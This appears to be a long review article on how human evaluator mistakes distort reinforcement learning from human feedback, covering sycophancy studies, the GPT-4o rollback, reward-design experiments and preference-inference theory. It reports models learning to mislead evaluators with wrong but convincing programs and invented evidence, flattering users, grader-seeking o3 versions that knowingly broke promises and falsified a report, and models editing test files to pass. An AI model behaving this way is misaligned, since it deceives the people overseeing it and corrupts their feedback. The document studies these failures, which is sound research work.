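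Dandekar and colleagues also prove, for a simple case with error-free preferences, that an evaluator who misjudges an action's value by δ can lower the trained policy's return by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. If γ is 0.99, this limit is a hundred times δ. They recommend telling evaluators about the system's known limitations or regularly showing them how the current policy behaves.

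### Too little time, skill or attention

Some flaws take work to find even when they are in plain view of a person who understands the situation. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, while a separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts. Refusals to answer, which are obvious at a glance, lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors, which have to be checked, and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

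Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of a whole response and let it affect how they judge each detail. The researchers slipped in some responses that belonged to a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated these lower than the response beside them more than 97% of the time, so simple carelessness does not explain why they miss flaws. But the crowdworkers also reported more factual errors and contradictions in the misplaced responses, although putting a text under the wrong prompt doesn't make it less factual.

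A confident tone can make people miss factual errors. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive responses than in cautious ones. They found more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without these instructions, while the researchers found fewer. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' error reports would have learned to associate caution with more factual errors instead of fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own labels may also be biased.

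Part of the explanation is psychological. According to *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), people tend to believe information that is easy to process, so evaluations need to separate fluent language from factual correctness. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators of language models often skimmed or matched keywords instead of checking the reasoning. An answer that mentioned the right countries and institutions could seem correct even when it connected them wrongly. The evaluators also struggled to detect logical contradictions.

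Fluent explanations can make flaws harder to spot. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers matched the wrong answers to the correct ones in format and detail so that people couldn't identify them by appearance alone. Some participants had the full article, some the three most relevant paragraphs, and some a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

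The paragraphs saved time, and participants who used them judged the answers about as well as those with the full article. The explanations also saved time, but participants who read them accepted more answers and detected fewer of the errors, while remaining highly confident. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so the result applies to one-sided explanations. But some of the explanations showed why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers left those in.

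People with expertise and a clear warning can still miss errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recruited 12 people with teaching experience to rate each teaching video first on their own and then with scores and comments from an AI judge. The researchers changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale and kept only the 26 changes that a person could identify as wrong from the video alone. Participants were told to "verify, don't copy" and rated how far they agreed with the AI's scores. Those ratings would distinguish a randomly chosen planted error from a randomly chosen correct score only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

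In some medical settings, reviewers remove most of the serious errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 audited AI-written drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used that draft removed the false details, and the least experienced left them in.

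Omissions are harder to notice, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. The emergency department audit found six drafts with an omission. When physicians wrote notes for the same patients without AI, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. This suggests most of the items were minor. It also means many of these physicians would probably not have marked a draft down for leaving the item out.

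These results come from very different tasks, and several of the studies were small, so they can't be averaged into a general rate of human error. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that little research exists on why and how ordinary users check AI output.

### Why more comparisons do not help

The detection rate matters because the reward model learns from a mixture of people who caught the flaw and people who missed it. Return to the example with three outputs, where A has a score of 1.39 and B a score of 0. Suppose that C contains a flaw and that evaluators catch it with probability *q*. When they catch it, they prefer C to B 10% of the time. When they miss it, they prefer C 90% of the time. Then

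P(C preferred to B) = 0.1 × q + 0.9 × (1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8 × q

| Probability of catching the flaw | C preferred to B | Learned score of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | +2.20 |
| 0.3 | 66% | +0.66 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 34% | −0.66 |
| 1 | 10% | −2.20 |

C earns a higher reward than B whenever *q* is below 0.5. If *q* is below 0.125, C also earns more than A, and training moves the policy towards the flawed output.

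Collecting more comparisons only reduces the reward model's uncertainty about these scores. If *q* is 0.3, ten comparisons still leave an 8% chance that B wins more often than C, which would give the right ranking by luck. With a hundred comparisons, the chance is below 0.1%.

Majority voting helps only when most individual judgements are right, so here it makes the error larger. If five people judge each pair independently and the majority decides, C wins 78% of the comparisons instead of 66%, and its score rises from 0.66 to 1.27.

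Pooling what people notice works better than pooling their verdicts. If the five evaluators can point out flaws to one another before they choose, and everyone recognises the flaw once someone points it out, only one of them needs to notice it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and C's score falls to −1.18. Pooling also produces more false alarms. If each person wrongly objected to a good output 10% of the time, at least one of the five would object 41% of the time, and somebody would have to check those objections. The 83% figure also holds only if people miss the flaw independently of one another, and five people who watch the robot hand through the same camera will probably all miss it.

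### Is it enough to be right on average?

Individual mistakes can matter even when evaluators are right on average, because they reduce the reward model's penalty for a flaw. In the example, if evaluators catch the flaw 60% of the time, the reward model still ranks C below B, but C's score is only −0.32, compared with −2.20 if everyone had caught it. Any attractive feature worth more than 0.32, such as a more confident tone, would put C back above B.

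High overall accuracy also doesn't show that evaluators can recognise every kind of flaw. Suppose they choose the better output in 90% of ordinary comparisons, but 2% of all comparisons involve a flaw they usually miss, and they choose correctly in only 34% of those. Their overall accuracy is still 88.9%, yet the reward model scores the flawed output higher, and training then makes that output more common. To prevent this, evaluators would have to choose correctly more often than not for each kind of flaw the policy could learn to produce.

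Theoretical work is similarly mixed. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that a small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can make the learned reward arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Under some assumptions, the error in the reward should be small on average. This is somewhat reassuring when the errors are unrelated to what the policy is trained to achieve. But reinforcement learning searches for outputs that the reward model scores too highly, so the average case may be a poor guide to the result of training. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* reports that worst-case safety guarantees are impossible in many reasonable settings.

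Evaluators who are right on average may become wrong as the policy changes. In the CUDA example, suppose that half of the silent logs so far came from hidden failures. An evaluator who thinks each silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure then values these logs correctly on average, at −2. When CUDA has an even chance of installing, these judgements reward the policy for hiding errors. Once the policy always hides errors, every silent log conceals a failure worth −5, and an evaluator who still assumes a 50% chance overestimates each log by 3.

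Lang and colleagues show that this gap would vanish for an evaluator who knew the current policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it. That evaluator could give correct feedback on average without looking at the logs. Real evaluators have to infer what the policy is doing from the logs, where it has learned to suppress messages.

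## Do models learn to exploit what people miss?

The CUDA assistant is a mathematical example. To find out whether real language models learn to exploit human mistakes, researchers have to compare what people approve with what is correct, before and after training.

Researchers have to distinguish three behaviours that can earn undeserved approval. If someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a mistake in its sales forecast, the chatbot could please its evaluators by praising the plan. Some evaluators may know about the mistake and still prefer the praise, so a tool that finds mistakes would not solve the problem. The chatbot could instead exploit a blind spot, for example by offering a new forecast with an error that evaluators rarely check for. More time or better tools would help evaluators catch that error. Or the chatbot could reason about its grader, the person or program that scores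 its answers, and write whatever it expects to score well. It might then behave well only when it is being graded, even if the grader never makes a mistake.

A model can please people or exploit their blind spots even if it has no information about its evaluators. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that unclear concepts and weak causal tests can lead researchers to read too much into behaviour that looks like deception or sycophancy.

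### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) uses two tasks with known right answers and distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward, which represents the true objective, is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't. The human reward is 1 if a person with limited time judges the output correct. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that person's judgement, and it is the only one the policy trains on. If only the training reward rises, people can still recognise and reject the bad outputs. If the human reward also rises while the oracle reward stays flat, people will believe the model has improved when it hasn't.

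In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One learned from about 8,500 human judgements of answers and arguments in this task. The other learned from about 39,000 general comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule correlated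 with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as evaluators correlated with each other (0.63). Evaluators' verdicts correlated less closely with whether the programs were correct (0.49).

In the main study, 35 native English speakers judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgements, and none of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. Each task used 250 questions.

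| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the set-ups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. In both reading set-ups they approved about two thirds of these wrong answers, so another round of their feedback would have rewarded most of them.

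The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. As a control, the researchers trained models directly on the oracle reward. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed training reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

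The wrong programs show how a model can exploit what evaluators miss. One program from the trained model passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original model's program typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators found them hard to read and relied on their own simple tests instead. In the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted an answer about journal publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

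Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on this model it did little better than guessing. Perhaps deliberate sabotage produces an internal signal that is absent when a model learns to fool people as a side effect of training.

### The missing passages

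The reading results may be largely due to an unusual training set-up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and reran the experiment with the general reward model. They found that neither reward model was given the passage when it scored an answer, so it could judge how convincing an argument sounded but could not check the argument against the passage.

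The policy didn't see much of the passage either, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated about 86 to 88% of them as insufficient. In most cases, then, the policy could only guess and argue well for its guess. When the researchers reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The missing text could also explain the invented evidence, since a model can't quote text it hasn't seen.

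Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 couldn't process such long texts. They also instructed the policy to explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. They blame that pattern entirely on the missing passages, although this test suggests that the older model or instructions also contributed. They didn't test those two changes separately. The absence of the pattern also doesn't prove that people would have been safe from misleading arguments, because arguments can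 become more persuasive while accuracy stays the same.

Only a new human study could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one or retrain a model on the programming task. They found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. However, they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

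The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to show what happens when supervision is flawed, and that they never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deception. They withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check long articles either, and because judges in earlier research had not seen the passages. They added that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

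Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They also say that the paper never mentions that information was missing. This is slightly unfair, because an appendix table lists the inputs used to train the task-specific reward model and the passage is not among them, though the table gives this without comment.

There is still evidence that a policy can learn to fool real people from a reward that can't check its claims. The human evaluators had the passage, but they still approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained. However, the reading experiment is an extreme case of partial observation, and it is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF would have this effect. The programming result is more convincing because the reward tested what the programs did, much as evaluators would. But it comes from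 ten evaluators and one small model, and nobody has repeated it with the full problem descriptions.

The rerun also suggests that a policy is likely to exploit blind spots when it has little chance of earning reward by answering correctly. Without the passage, almost the only way for the policy to score higher was to make a better argument. Once it could read the passage, it could earn reward by getting the answer right. Tasks that are too difficult for the policy may have the same effect as withholding the passage, even if the policy has all the relevant information.

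### How training amplifies agreement

People may like flattery even when they notice it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" broadly, for responses that exploit evaluators' quirks to look better than they are. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it more narrowly as affirming what a user believes even when this conflicts with the facts or sound judgement.

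Earlier research had linked this behaviour to human feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy tends to increase with model size, and that Sharma and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. This preference remained after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

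Shapira and colleagues work out how such a preference passes through the reward model into the policy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. If evaluators prefer agreeing answers to corrections 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts agreeing answers ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections have another, training with a KL penalty of strength β gives

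odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(score gap / β)

| How often evaluators prefer agreement | Agreement before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 20% | 23% | 65% |
| 60% | 20% | 27% | 94% |

A slight preference among evaluators can therefore become a strong tendency in the policy. The same process favours accuracy if evaluators prefer corrections even slightly.

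When scores vary within each group, the general result is

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

Cov is the covariance, over the starting model's answers, between agreeing with the false belief and exp(r/β). It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r/β). If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, the covariance is zero and training has no agreement to amplify.

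Agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons and still become less common after training. Suppose evaluators compare one agreeing answer with ten equally common corrections. It beats nine of them 60% of the time but loses to the tenth, an excellent correction, 98% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all the comparisons, but its score is slightly below the corrections' average, so light training would make agreement slightly less common. Shapira and colleagues prove that, as long as the preferences fit the formula, the direction of change under light training depends on the average of the log-odds, ln(wins/losses), so a few very strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones.

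To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less common on the others.

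The reward models favoured correction on most questions, but training would have made a large minority of mistakes more common. The share depends on the responses, which the researchers produced by instructing a model to agree or disagree.

Evaluators might prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user. They might also share the user's mistake and so think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this second problem should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but many chatbots collect feedback this way.

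They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the simplest case, it subtracts the score gap (0.41 in the 60% row) from the score of every agreeing answer. To apply this correction, developers would need a program that reliably recognises agreement, including indirect agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

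### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

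OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

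Neither account gives the weights OpenAI used for these signals, but a modest change in weights can reverse the result. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 2 points lower on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

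Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports a different account, which employees gave to the New York Times. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about the new version's sycophancy before its release. Four said users in the trial had preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. On this account, people inside the company had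 correctly identified the flaw, but managers gave more weight to the users' reactions.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. But as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the restored version was one of the last couple of updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, was less validating, although some users found it cold and protested at losing the older model.

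OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. Problems with a model's behaviour or personality can now block a release even if the other measurements look good.

The flattery was easy to see, and many users objected to it as soon as the update was widely available. But a thumbs-up records only whether someone liked an answer, and people can like answers that are bad for them over time. Complaints, and staff who knew how to interpret them, led to the correction. How much the ratings contributed to the flattery is less certain. OpenAI says user feedback likely amplified it, but neither of its accounts reports a test that removed only that feedback.

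### Behaviour that depends on the grader

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers do the same thing, so it is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model takes its grader into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and measuring how much its behaviour changes. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

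Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model could learn to skip difficult software tests because doing so has always been rewarded, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model would stop skipping them if it learned that its grader had started penalising this.

To change the model's beliefs, the researchers trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The grader and users had to disagree because, in early tests with documents about only one party, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to help the user. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behave, so that the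 model would have no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers could have put the same information in the prompt, but a capable model might have recognised this as a test. In one trial, a model treated a stated conflict between the grader and the users as a test and sided with the users.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The tests covered three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Each test created a conflict between two of the following four: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European Union laws. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

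The model increasingly sided with the grader during the run. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing the documents. The trend was clear on average, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

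| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. In one example, the late version noted in its written reasoning that the leadership treated broken promises as failures, but that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed. It described its own plan as "explicit deception", then made the promise and broke it. The effect was also much larger in the late version in a separate test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

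The late version of the model already broke promises about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so that figure does not show that the documents taught it to. Its behaviour changed mainly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished.

To check the method against known answers, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it measured a slight preference for the grader in the copy trained to please users. This may be because the original model already favoured the grader.

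They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the model based on gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so the trained models appear to have learned a general tendency to follow the grader as well as how to cheat by editing test files.

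All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The grader was an automated program, so these experiments don't show that a model works out which mistakes a human evaluator will miss.

If evaluators notice broken promises and penalise them, a model may learn to keep its promises, or it may learn that this grader checks for broken promises. Better evaluators alone would not solve this problem, because the model would behave the same way in either case as long as it expected the grader to check. Højmark and colleagues suspect that as models become more aware of how people train them, safety training will increasingly teach them what graders check for instead of the intended behaviour. They cite preliminary support from an earlier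 experiment, in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

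## Does seeing a flaw tell people how to fix the reward?

Anyone who watches the CoastRunners boat go in circles can say that it should stop. Changing the reward so that the boat races instead is a separate task, and even people trained in reinforcement learning often get it wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people with experience in the field as they designed one.

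### Experts and a reward with four numbers

The task uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and must then return to the water. The true objective is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

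One correct reward simply gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants used other numbers to guide the learning. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and each had to train at least three policies in that time. Booth and colleagues then worked out the best policy for each submitted reward. That policy behaved correctly for 83% of the rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

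One participant submitted these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

This ranking of states looks sensible, but training maximises total reward. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. If the creature reaches the food without becoming thirsty, it earns 2.7 on the way, about 10 while it eats, and −9 on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty. The round trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Standing at the water earns 0.3 per step, so the best policy for this reward is to keep drinking and never eat.

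Most of the experts (83%) at some point set rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. One participant explained aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the creature at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The result resembles the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, where the policy never leaves the intermediate state. Booth and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that non-experts take the same short-sighted view when giving feedback to a system.

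A good reward can also look bad because of the algorithm that learns from it. In separate experiments, the researchers trained policies on 5,196 reward functions for this task and changed one setting at a time. With one reward, the trained policy kept the creature free of hunger for about 47 of the 200 steps when the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's was 0.8, but for only about 6 when the weight was 0.99. When the researchers ranked all the rewards by how well the resulting policies did, the rankings under different settings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. Rankings of 107 rewards that the experts had tried were also mostly unrelated across four algorithms.

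The experts' final choices reflected this. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that their final reward did markedly worse than another they had tried with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "markedly worse" was four steps per episode, which is low. The researchers also tested the rewards with standard algorithms and settings instead of each expert's own, so some of these experts may have picked the best reward for the algorithm they were using. That would still be a problem for anyone who later changed the algorithm.

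When a person sees bad behaviour, the cause may be the reward or the training. If it is the training, editing the reward may stop the behaviour for now but cause new problems later. Booth and colleagues studied only one toy task, and their experts set the reward values directly, which evaluators in RLHF never do. But when evaluators only choose between outputs, the learning system still has to infer what was wrong with the rejected one.

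### One set of choices, many possible rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any attempt to infer what people want from what they do faces the same problem: different combinations of goals and ability can explain the same behaviour. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be a bad player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose, and every move fits both descriptions.

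They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a "planner", a rule that turns a reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The system can observe only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. In particular, let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p does with its negative. Then

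(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R act in exactly the same way.

The formula for comparisons has the same symmetry, because its predictions depend only on the score gap times *k*, which sets how reliably people pick the better option. If *k* is 1 and A scores 1.39 above B, the formula predicts that evaluators will prefer A 80% of the time. It makes the same prediction if *k* is −1 and A scores 1.39 below B. The reward model scores A higher only because its designers assumed that *k* is positive.

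More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system knows what the person would do in every situation. Without any assumption about the planner, whatever the system then does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence. This ambiguity is separate from the one Lang and colleagues found under partial observation, and it remains even when the evaluator sees everything.

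When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). Some absurd pairs are simpler still, such as one describing a person with no preferences who follows fixed habits, or one describing a person whose reward is 1 for whatever they do. A reasonable account of human biases needs a longer program than either. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

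The theorem matters for reward learning because evaluators make mistakes. If they prefer an answer that contains a factual error, they may have missed the error or they may not care about it, and their choice is the same either way. People would readily say that the evaluators missed it, because they already believe that hardly anyone wants false answers. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and note that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

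The result does not rule out learning a reward once a designer has supplied assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current methods can perform well on many well-specified problems. For a limited task, modest assumptions may be enough. For example, a robot that loads a dishwasher can infer that someone who grabs a falling plate doesn't want it to break, without a complete theory of human bias. Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want without solving the general problem. Developers can also train evaluators to give feedback in the way the system will interpret it.

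This reply assumes that evaluators usually choose the better output. That is roughly true for flaws that people recognise, so the reply is convincing there, but it is much weaker for flaws they usually miss, because the assumption is then false.

### When the system misreads a correction

Even an accurate correction can produce the wrong reward if the reward model cannot represent what the person cares about. Suppose evaluators always prefer the accurate answer to the inaccurate one, but the reward model's only input is length. If the accurate answer is the longer one in 70% of comparisons, the best fit is a reward that puts longer answers ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 above shorter ones. Training on this reward then produces long answers, whether or not they are accurate. The problem is hard to detect from the data because, when only length is considered, the evaluators' choices match those of people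 who favour long answers and make mistakes 30% of the time, even though the evaluators made none.

Modern reward models can represent far more than length, but they still can't take into account anything their designers leave out. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the reward models never received the passage, so they could not learn to prefer answers that matched it. Rubrics can have the same gap. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the trained model improved mainly on criteria that checked whether answers were complete or included certain things, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined.

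A system can also be wrong about which options the person had in mind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the same shelf has a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

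The formula for choices gives the size of this error. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely theories, that the shopper values the flashy packet either 2 points more than the other or 2 points less. If the robot assumes that the shopper compared both packets, the purchase has a probability of 88% under the first theory and 12% under the second, so the robot becomes 88% confident that the shopper likes flashy packaging. If it took into account that the shopper had seen only one packet, its confidence would stay at 50%.

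Similarly, a user editing a chatbot's answer might correct the tone but leave a wrong date in place. A system that assumes the user considered every possible edit will treat the date as acceptable.

Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mismatch between the options a person has and the options a robot assumes they have, using a simulated person who demonstrated paths across maps with patches of lava. For every kind, the median loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its behaviour. They also prove that some mismatches cancel out on average if the person would give the same feedback with either set of options. But the worst kind produced losses about ten times as large as the maximum for the two most similar kinds. It occurs when the person's set lacks the best option and each set includes some options that the other doesn't. In an extreme case,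 the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot learns the opposite of the true reward.

In a further test, a small and natural assumption by the simulated person led the robot to learn a badly wrong reward. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the place where a task ends. The robot treated the goal as just one feature of the map. The best path the person considered was long and crossed some lava, while another path avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The robot treated the lava-free path as one the person had rejected.

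Comparisons are safer than demonstrations in this respect because the system has a record of which two outputs it showed. It still has no record of whether the evaluator read both to the end.

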